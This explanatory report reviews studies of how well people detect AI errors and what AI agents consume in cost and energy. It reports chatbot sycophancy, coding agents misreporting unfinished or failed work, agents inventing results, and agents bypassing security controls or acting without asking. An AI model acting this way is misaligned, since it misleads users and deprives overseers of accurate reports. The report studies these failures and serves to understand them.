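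The second step, in which participants chose from the chatbots' suggestions, comes closer to showing whether users notice wrong answers. The chatbots suggested the right condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants included it in their final answer in only about one third. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

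Assuming every condition on the participants' lists came from the chatbot, they kept about 68% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones. If leaving out a suggestion counts as doubting it, they doubted 44% of the wrong suggestions (hits) and 32% of the correct ones (false alarms). This gives a d′ of about 0.3, even lower than the 0.5 for people who took an automated aid's advice on manoeuvres. The estimate is rough because some participants will have added conditions of their own, and some may have left out a correct one because they thought a single answer was enough.

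A user also sees only one of the answers the chatbot might have given. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Either reply might have looked reasonable on its own. Other errors were easier to spot, as when a chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some participants managed the chatbot's mistakes. One appears to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the conditions the chatbot suggested.

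These models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. They also had another AI model play the participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each case did not predict real people's scores. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

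Even medical training does not reliably make people with AI assistance as accurate as the AI alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment with the older GPT-3.5 model, also found no evidence that people who consulted the model answered questions more accurately than the model alone.

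### The cues people go by

When asked to explain their choice, one participant in the medical study wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A person's confident tone is often some evidence that they are right, because many people speak more hesitantly when unsure. A chatbot's tone is a poor guide, as the confidence traps in WildChat illustrate. The wrong answers in those cases often came with exact details and real-sounding sources, which would reassure a careful reader more than a careless one.

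Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such supporting detail. They first watched 16 people with varying experience of chatbots answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

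Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, their hit rate and false-alarm rate for spotting errors both fell, which mainly reflects a higher threshold for doubt, with no clear gain in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With an explanation, participants also felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one way an error might come to light. Links to sources, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong answers.

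The experiment did not vary length or fluency separately. Kim and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that readers who don't follow an argument closely may judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise. They also point out that developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, which probably explains why chatbots explain so much without being asked. If training rewards detail in general, wrong answers will tend to be detailed too, and detail will become a less useful sign that an answer is right.

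Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This is encouraging for lay users, because spotting a contradiction takes careful reading but no knowledge of the subject. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

People mostly say that knowing the subject helps them notice wrong answers. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate, especially on subjects they knew. One said they sometimes noticed a mistake because "that was a weird way to say it". These accounts probably overstate people's ability, because people can't recall errors they never noticed. Odd wording is also a weak cue now that chatbots write fluently about almost anything.

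### When the user already believes something false

Users have little reason to check an answer that agrees with what they already think. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for study material on the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years, when the cycle takes about eleven. The student has not asked whether the claim is true, and the chatbot can provide a useful-looking list of search terms without mentioning that it is false.

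*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. When a student or professor asked for reading on a false statement, the models objected in 65.3% of their answers. They objected more often when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

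Many of the objections were easy to miss. Typically, fewer than half of the answers that objected contained a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The rest used softer phrases, such as that a claim "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all answers to these requests, 29.4% mixed objections with praise or confirmation, often with the agreement first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 60.1%.

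An experiment with 300 crowdworkers found that people could read an answer objecting to a false claim as neutral or even as agreement, and that such answers may fail to correct the mistaken belief. The researchers had labelled these answers as corrections, so a test that only records whether the model objected would count them as successes. For a user who misreads one, the result is much the same as getting a wrong answer, even though the correct information was on the screen.

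*Confirmation bias* offers some evidence that it helps to show users arguments for both possible answers to a question. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw such arguments were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong than participants who did not.

### Wrong answers that people like

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate their behaviour more than is warranted. Unlike with a wrong date, the user may prefer the sycophantic answer to a better one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

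The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read an answer that either defended or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. Participants who got sycophantic answers felt 62% and 43% more strongly that they were in the right in the two imagined cases, and 25% more strongly in the live conversations. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

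Participants rated the chatbot more highly when it was sycophantic. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report ratings from one of the imagined cases and from the live conversations. Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher than that of the critical ones in both, and said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. Their trust in its competence was 6% higher in the imagined case and 8% higher in the live conversations. They described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many mistook agreement for an independent opinion.

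The effects held whether or not participants were familiar with AI, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that anyone can be susceptible. But they measured familiarity by how many models a person had heard of, not by training in programming or machine learning, so the result doesn't show whether technical experts would resist flattery better.

The live experiment also compared two extreme versions of the chatbot. One was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being scolded more than they liked being flattered. The researchers also had only one side's account of each conflict, so they could not be certain who was right. The imagined cases are stronger on this point because Reddit's readers had at least reached a verdict.

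In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one they most wanted to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from random choice. They tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. At least some people can evidently tell the styles apart when they compare them directly, and many who pick the sycophantic one are not picking it for its accuracy.

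More flattery does not necessarily win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one was told to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement. In one study, 200 people discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

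Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. In a separate test of factual questions, where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version had been right in 81.9% of cases, the ordinary one in 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one in 8.7%.

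| Version of the model | Accuracy under pressure | Respect and satisfaction, as participants rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower than all other versions |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

The accuracy figures come from the factual test, while the participants talked about matters of opinion or their own emails, where they would have met few clear factual errors. The results therefore don't show that people overlooked nine wrong answers in ten. The quality of the final emails also did not differ significantly between versions. The ratings do suggest that user satisfaction is a poor indicator of whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure.

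The ordinary version was also fairly sycophantic without instructions. It agreed with users' stated views in 71.7% of cases on one test, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared how much models agreed with users and flattered them, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

Sycophancy makes it harder to count failures from users' reactions. A voter who gets a wrong date might complain after missing the deadline, but someone who gets unwarranted praise may rate the answer highly, so the provider records a success. Cheng and colleagues warn that training models on such ratings can make them more sycophantic, and that developers have little commercial reason to stop if users keep coming back.

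Some users notice flattery, and the GPT-4o update of 2025 drew a public backlash for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed comments from people who had noticed ChatGPT flattering them. Many had become suspicious of superlatives. Others compared its answers with books, search results or other chatbots, or tested it on writing of their own whose quality they already knew. One commenter pretended to be a different person to see whether the assessment would change. None of these checks requires technical knowledge, but people who write comments about sycophancy are already looking for it, so their success doesn't show how often other users notice it.

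## Whether people notice faults in work done by agents

Most of an agent's work happens out of view, whereas a wrong answer in a chat appears on the screen in full. If the manager of a small gym asks an agent to write a program that works out what each member owes, the agent may read old records, write the program, run it and correct it several times before the manager sees anything. The manager then receives a finished program and the agent's description of what it did, and has to decide what to check. A fault in the program can also do more damage than one in a single answer, because the program repeats the error every month.

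### Why a test can pass and prove nothing

The gym program resembles one of the tasks in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. All 36 participants could program, and each completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, silently defective in another and visibly broken in the third. The compulsory automatic check failed only the visibly broken code, and a comment then explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that a pass covered basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

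In the billing task, the program had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silently defective version ignored refunds as well. With invented amounts, three possible tests give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective program |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
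| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The test with the cancelled charge is a sensible one, since it checks a real requirement, but it cannot reveal this defect. Only the test with the refund can. A pass is evidence against a defect only to the extent that the defect would have made the test fail:

odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × P(pass if defective) ÷ P(pass if correct)

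Both probabilities are 1 for the first two tests, so these tests don't change the odds. The odds were even in this experiment because half of the first versions that passed the compulsory check were defective. Participants didn't know that proportion, but in most cases where they missed the defect, they were still confident in their solution.

In 23 of the 71 attempts at silently defective tasks, participants' own checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code.

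### Who found the defects

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between the rounds they saw how well their first three solutions had done. They checked no more often afterwards, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements. They recognised the defect in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. Every participant got this feedback, so there was no group without it for comparison, and practice may explain part of the improvement. A gym manager would get similar feedback only when a member disputed a bill.

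The results also depended heavily on the defect. Participants resolved the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts. Another task required the program to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but the defective version also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Only 1 of 12 participants resolved that defect, although their average confidence was 4.08 out of 5. The overall rate of 39% could have been much higher or lower with a different set of six defects.

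Programming skill made a large difference, but the groups at either end were small:

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Each person had two silent defects to repair, so the beginners' 16.7% is two repairs in twelve attempts, and a third repair would have raised it to 25%. Experience with AI agents, by contrast, had no detectable association with success. This matters for lay users, who can gain experience with agents by using them but don't learn programming that way.

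Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect as on those where they missed it, but part of this gap is probably due to the time they spent repairing the defects they found. Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than their confidence. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they resolved.

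A visible failure did not make people more careful for long, if at all. Participants resolved 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visibly broken task in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. They did better when the silent defect came immediately after the broken task than when one correct task came in between. This is only weak evidence that vigilance fades after a single success, because just six people had a correct task in between. In interviews before the experiment, regular AI users described something similar. One checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job, and another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

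### Agents' reports of their own work

A user who cannot inspect the work will probably rely on the agent's own description of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of what the agents had done. It found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 reports.

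The researchers also analysed 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, typically after doing real work that fell short of what it reported. One agent announced that a website was "deployed and healthy" after submitting a repair. The health check was real, but it was of the older version, which was still running.

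Users could spot some of these errors without technical knowledge. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 after it had added four, and the user asked how that could be. The false health report is much harder for a lay user to catch, because they would have to know that the result named an older version. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out the problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity (the means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes). These users had already become suspicious, so the figures don't cover errors that nobody challenged.

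Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming a complete review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unread files (27.5%).

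The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The percentages therefore don't apply to agents' work in general. Within the experiment, however, a report that mentioned no gap was weak evidence that the agent had looked at every file. Agents read something from every file in 366 runs, and in another 622 they did not and never said so. Even if none of the 366 reports mentioned a gap, only 37% of the reports that mentioned none (366 of 988) would have come from runs in which the agent read something from every file.

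The false claims also hid faults in the material under review. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects. Agents that had touched every file still missed 32.4%, so even a true claim of completeness did not mean that an agent had found every defect.

Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, checked the builders' final reports against the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as about 13%, but the pattern is plausible. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training may reward an appearance of completion, which would encourage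 agents to overstate their success but not to understate it.

Users could also ask a second AI to check the report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work, and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of the false or unsupported claims, and 78.8% of its flags were right. A more elaborate detector built on the same model flagged 87.0% of them, and 90.9% of its flags were right. Anyone could ask the simple question, but the second AI would need the work records as well as the report.

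### Serious failures that are hard to see

The coding experiment and the studies of reports mostly concern whether the work is correct or complete. An agent can also deliver the right result in a way the user would never have allowed, for example by switching off a security control that was blocking it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected such failures from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups, then used an AI model to find and label failures in all the posts. It identified 4,367 posts describing at least one failure, and 6,623 instances in total.

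In the largest group (29.0% of instances), agents stopped too early, kept running without progress or wasted resources. In the next three groups, they departed from instructions or plans (26.8%), misrepresented actions, tools or sources (17.3%) and overstepped their authority (15.7%). The three smaller groups covered social failings such as flattery and overconfidence, leaks of information, and tricks that satisfied a test without doing the job. The shares describe what people chose to post, mostly in communities about coding or AI.

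The researchers then recruited 73 experienced users of agents, 45% of whom worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Each participant read five short scenarios, each illustrating a different category of failure, and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Categories rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed). Failures that participants considered serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, giving other agents too much access, and misreporting what had been done.

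This correlation does not show that people miss the most serious failures most often, because participants read an account that already described the failure and imagined how visible it would have been. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. A failure can also seem more serious because it is hidden, which may explain part of the correlation.

Participants' reports of their own experience have a similar weakness. Of the 17 people asked, 15 said they had experienced an agent that gave in to the user against the evidence. Fewer reported a bypassed security control (5 of 17) or a leak of information (1 of 14). People can report only the failures they noticed, so we would expect few reports of hidden failures even if these were common. Mittal and colleagues found that people reported more experience of the categories they considered easier to notice.

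People report even fewer failures when they have to recall them without examples. When the researchers asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. A provider that asks its customers what went wrong would therefore miss failures that they could recognise from an example.

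Some participants had changed how they worked. One had learned to compare the files before and after each change instead of trusting the agent's summary. A lay user can do the same with a letter by using a word processor's tracked changes, but with program code they can see only that something changed.

### Building software without programming

People who cannot read code increasingly use agents to write it. In this practice, called vibe coding, a person describes the program in ordinary language, judges it mainly by running it, and asks for changes until it seems right. *Vibe coding* (2025) concluded from videos of people at work that expertise in programming and AI is essential to doing this well. But none of the videos showed a non-programmer, so the study has no direct evidence of how non-programmers would manage.

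Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, 54 each from three groups: professional developers, novices, and people without programming training or professional experience. The last group is close to this report's definition of lay users. All three groups had similar views of the code, and the non-programmers were as aware as the professionals that code can look correct but hide deeper problems.

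Non-programmers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again when an error occurred, and more likely than either of the other groups to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only people who said they never checked it were non-programmers.

These are self-reports, and "checking" can mean anything from reading every line to opening the program once. The groups are also less distinct than they look. Of the 96 participants whose earlier answers the researchers could match, 25 had put themselves in a different group about four weeks before. After the researchers accounted for people's habits, group no longer predicted how often people checked, but those who did more coding without AI checked more often. Fawzy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people without formal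 training often missed errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning.

An error message may not help a user who cannot interpret it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed sessions in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI. The user noticed every failure but had no way to tell whether the attempts were getting closer to a solution.

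A primary-school teacher had more success building an app for managing school trips. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), she wrote the specification, tested the app and got its bugs corrected. The study, which she co-authored, concludes that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, although the tool still makes significant mistakes. She was better prepared than most lay users because she had completed an online AI course, building more than 20 other projects along the way. She also knew from her work what such an app has to do, and writing good tests requires that knowledge.

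That knowledge is less useful for security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) names authorisation on the server as a recurring requirement that users rarely state. Suppose a trips app stores children's medical notes and shows the button that opens them only to teachers. If the server doesn't also check who is asking, a parent who knows the right web address could read the notes. A teacher who tried every screen would see nothing wrong. The paper notes that many agents still leave security review to the user, and advises treating such apps as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users.

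### When the user knows the job but not the technology

None of these studies separately measured how much knowledge of the task and knowledge of the technology help people find faults. The coding experiment suggests that task knowledge could help a lot, because nearly all the repairs followed a check aimed at the task's requirements. Designing the decisive billing test requires realising that a full refund should bring the balance to zero, which a gym manager knows without being able to program. The manager could also run the test if the finished program has a form for entering charges.

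But the participants had a written brief that listed the requirements, while a manager may never have put them into words. The timetable task also shows that knowing the subject isn't always enough to catch a defect. Almost anyone can see that a class ending at 10:00 doesn't clash with one starting at 10:00, yet 11 of the 12 participants let the defect through.

Office tasks raise the same problem. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers and found that the agents sometimes invented results to make their work look finished. For instance, they had trouble reading figures from scanned bills, which people do easily. When asked to design a web page, two thirds of the human workers made versions that adapted to laptops, phones and tablets, while every agent made a page that worked only on laptops. A shop owner could discover this by opening the page on a phone,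 but would see nothing wrong on a laptop. Agents released since 2025 may make fewer such mistakes.

An invented figure in a spreadsheet can look exactly like a real one. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) puts the success rate of spreadsheet agents at 44–70% on realistic tests and notes that their decisions become the sheet's values and formulas. A bookkeeper may notice a total that is far too high, but an invented $43.20 among 200 bills would not stand out. The reliable check is to compare each entry with its bill, which takes no technical skill but can take nearly as long as typing in the figures.

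Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every entry. If 10 of the 200 entries are invented, a user who compares 20 entries with the bills has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. A single invented figure is reason enough to distrust the whole sheet. If only one entry is invented, the chance of finding it with the same size of sample is 10%.

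## Whether users can see what an AI system consumes

The time a bookkeeper spends comparing an agent's entries with the bills is part of the cost of the work, but no invoice includes it. This time can easily exceed the time the agent saved. In a Reddit post that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, a user complained that supervising an agent took "several times longer than just doing it myself".

AI systems consume money, computation, electricity and water. Users see little of most of this consumption, partly because other people pay for and measure it.

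| Cost | Who pays | Who can measure it | What a chat screen usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's time | The user | The user, with a clock | Sometimes how long a task has been running |
| The user's money | The user or an employer | The provider, which counts tokens | A usage limit, or a running total for people who pay per token |
| Computation | The provider | The provider | Only a sign that the system is working |
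| Electricity | The data centre's operator, which passes the cost on | The operator | Nothing |
| Water and emissions | Partly the public | The operator for its own site; outsiders can only estimate | Nothing |

Under a flat subscription, the price doesn't depend on how much people use. A gym manager pays the same each month whether the agent finishes the billing program in ten steps or gets stuck and takes fifty. The provider bears the cost of the extra steps until the manager reaches a usage limit, and reaching it may be the first sign that anything is wrong. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 probably led to complaints from users who reached their limits this way.

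Many models also write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and chat products usually hide this text or show only a summary. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the energy use of models on Blackwell GPUs, a type of AI chip. A model generated 21–75% more tokens per problem with extended thinking switched on. The energy per token differed by less than 1%, so total energy use rose almost in proportion to the number of tokens. Two answers of the same length can therefore use very different amounts of energy, and the user notices at most a longer wait.

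Users can't see the electricity that an AI system uses in a distant data centre. A laptop that is working hard gets hot and drains its battery, but a phone connected to a busy data centre does neither. Data centres' electricity use is concentrated in a few places. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts it at more than 20% of Ireland's electricity consumption and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

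### Why long agent sessions are expensive

An agent calls the model once for each step. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software sends it the whole history of the session every time. If the session starts with c tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds d tokens, the model reads c tokens at the first step, c + d at the second and so on. Over n steps this adds up to

total input tokens = n·c + d·n(n−1)/2

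With c = 5,000 and d = 2,000, ten steps use 140,000 tokens and fifty steps use 2.7 million, about 19 times as many.

Providers reduce this cost by caching the results of processing earlier text, so the model fully processes only the new tokens. *Una giornata di Claude Code consuma più di due frigoriferi* (Bai, 2026) reports that AI companies charge about 10% of the full price for tokens read from the cache. The table shows the effect at an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, excluding the text the model writes and any charge for storing the cache.

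| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 140,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Of these, new tokens | 23,000 | 103,000 |
| Cost without caching | $0.70 | $13.50 |
| Cost with caching | $0.17 | $1.81 |

Caching lowers the bill for the long session by 87%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. Fifty steps cost about ten times as much as ten steps.

Real sessions show the same pattern. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. About 93% of them came from the cache, and the model wrote only 247 tokens in reply. In ordinary chat, the median prompt has 750 to 1,050 tokens.

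The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own Claude Code sessions, using the token counts that the program saves on the user's computer. Bai reports that Hausfather's 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, or 2.9 million per prompt. A plain chat exchange uses about a thousand tokens. Cache reads made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens and the text the model wrote made up 0.4%, so someone who judged token use by the length of the answers would have missed almost all of it.

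### When an agent runs on without progress

Each step processes everything before it again, so a wasted step uses more tokens the later it comes in a session. If the agent in the fifty-step example gets stuck after step 30, the last 20 steps account for 62% of all its input tokens.

Mittal and colleagues found 23 categories of failure on Reddit. The most common, at 15.4% of reported instances, was agents that kept running without making progress. Of the 17 experienced users who rated this failure, 11 had seen it happen. Agents that used far more resources than the task warranted made up another 9.1%, and agents that stopped too early, which does not waste resources, made up 4.5%. Together, these failures form the group on termination and resources, which accounted for 29.0% of reported instances.

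The group's share of reports rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month between January 2025 and June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people had begun to give agents larger tasks, in which waste is easier to notice. The reports are posts and recollections, so they can't be used to measure how often agents waste resources.

Some of this waste is obvious to anyone. One agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In another post, an agent called the model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have worked. Users can recognise that as wasteful only if they know a simpler method exists, and a lay user would probably see a slow agent that eventually delivered the right result.

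One participant in the study set limits on time and repeated attempts, and stopped the agent when it began to repeat itself. This requires no technical knowledge, only some idea of how long the task should take. A gym manager who has never commissioned a billing program, for example, can't tell whether 40 minutes is normal.

Researchers have given the problem little attention. Mittal and colleagues found three papers on preventing it, none of which dealt with an agent working on a user's behalf. They may have missed some, because researchers have no agreed name for the problem and use terms as different as "infinite agentic loop" and "semantic livelock".

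### Published figures for one query

The best-known energy figures describe short chat questions. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. It estimated emissions at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and water use at 0.26 millilitres. Adolf (2026) reports in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, and that the research organisation Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o.

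Other published figures are much higher. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, Ritchie (2025) says she had earlier assumed 3 Wh per query, which newer estimates suggested was about ten times too high. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load*, the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* still gives about 2 Wh for ChatGPT.

Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Google included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines on standby, and overheads such as cooling. The AI chips account for 58% of the total, according to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. Counting just the chips in active use would have given 0.10 Wh. *Where Does the Energy Go?* similarly found that measuring only the GPUs leaves out 41–45% of the system's power use.

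Google's water figure covers cooling at its own sites but not the water used by power stations. A presentation by Dotson cites 2023 figures showing that American data centres used 0.38 litres per kilowatt-hour directly and 4.52 litres indirectly. At the indirect rate, 0.24 Wh would add about 1.1 millilitres, making the total roughly five times Google's figure.

The emissions figure is also low because Google takes credit for its clean energy purchases. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models from tests on similar open ones. Its default emissions rate is 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, based on electricity from gas. At that rate, Google's median prompt would emit about 0.15 grams, again about five times Google's figure. TechRadar notes that no independent party has verified Google's data.

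Even with these corrections, a chat question is not a large burden. Including the extra water, a prompt uses about a quarter of a teaspoon. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, likewise concludes that a single query uses less energy than many people fear.

Agents use far more energy per prompt than chat does. Hausfather estimated that each prompt he typed into Claude Code used about 150 Wh, some 600 times the figure for a median chat question. Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so he converted his token counts using three published methods, which gave a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The result depends heavily on his assumption that rereading a cached token takes about a tenth of the energy of processing a new one, which he based on the difference in price. His estimated total over the eight weeks was about 170 kWh. Bai notes that multiplying Hausfather's number of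 prompts by the published figures for chat would have given 0.3 kWh.

One person's coding sessions may not be typical, and other comparisons give different ratios. Ferra.ru's *Анализ* (2026) reports that researchers at the Korean institute KAIST found that agents used, on average, 136.5 times as much electricity as an ordinary answer. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, says the energy use of agents is largely unexplored.

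Users who want a running figure have to rely on similar estimates. Hardwareluxx's *CO₂-Ausstoß von KI* describes ClaudeCarbon, a free tool that shows the estimated emissions of each session in Claude Code's status line. The tool's developer says he measured about 215 kilograms of emissions over four months and 367 sessions. The tool leaves out cooling and hardware production, and it calculates its values for Anthropic's largest model by tripling those for a smaller one. It also runs in a programmer's terminal, where few lay users would see it.

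People who pay per token might use their bills to estimate energy use. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, did something like this after spending nearly $6,000 on tokens in six months. He worked out the power use of one open model from the hardware's specifications, then assumed that the impact of the rest of his usage rose in line with its price.

That assumption can fail when someone compares different systems. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generated put 18–24% of model pairs in the wrong order of energy use. Among models that scored above 80% on a mathematics test, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three coding-agent systems and found that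 the one that used the fewest tokens consumed the most energy.

### What people believe, and what a label changes

In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people in spring 2025, most of them from academic or technical backgrounds. Nearly all (94.8%) said they were at least somewhat aware of AI's energy use, but the paper concludes that 88.3% misestimated it.

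The evidence for that second figure is weak. One question asked how the energy of a ChatGPT query compares with that of a Google search. Patkar and colleagues put a query at 0.30–0.40 Wh and a search at about 0.04 Wh, so the right answer is 7.5 to 10 times as much. They don't explain how they got 88.3%, or 68 people, but exactly 68 people chose two, five or ten times as much. If those are the people they counted as wrong, they included the 25 who chose ten, which is about right. On the Stanford review's figures of 2 Wh for a query and 0.3 Wh for a search, the ratio is just under seven, and five would have been the closest of the three answers.

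Another question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. Patkar and colleagues give 30 to 40 as the correct answer, but every participant answered 20, 50, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The 36 people who chose 20 or 50 were reasonably close. The misconception was clearest among the 21 people (27%) who chose 1,000 or more, underestimating the energy of a prompt by a factor of at least 25.

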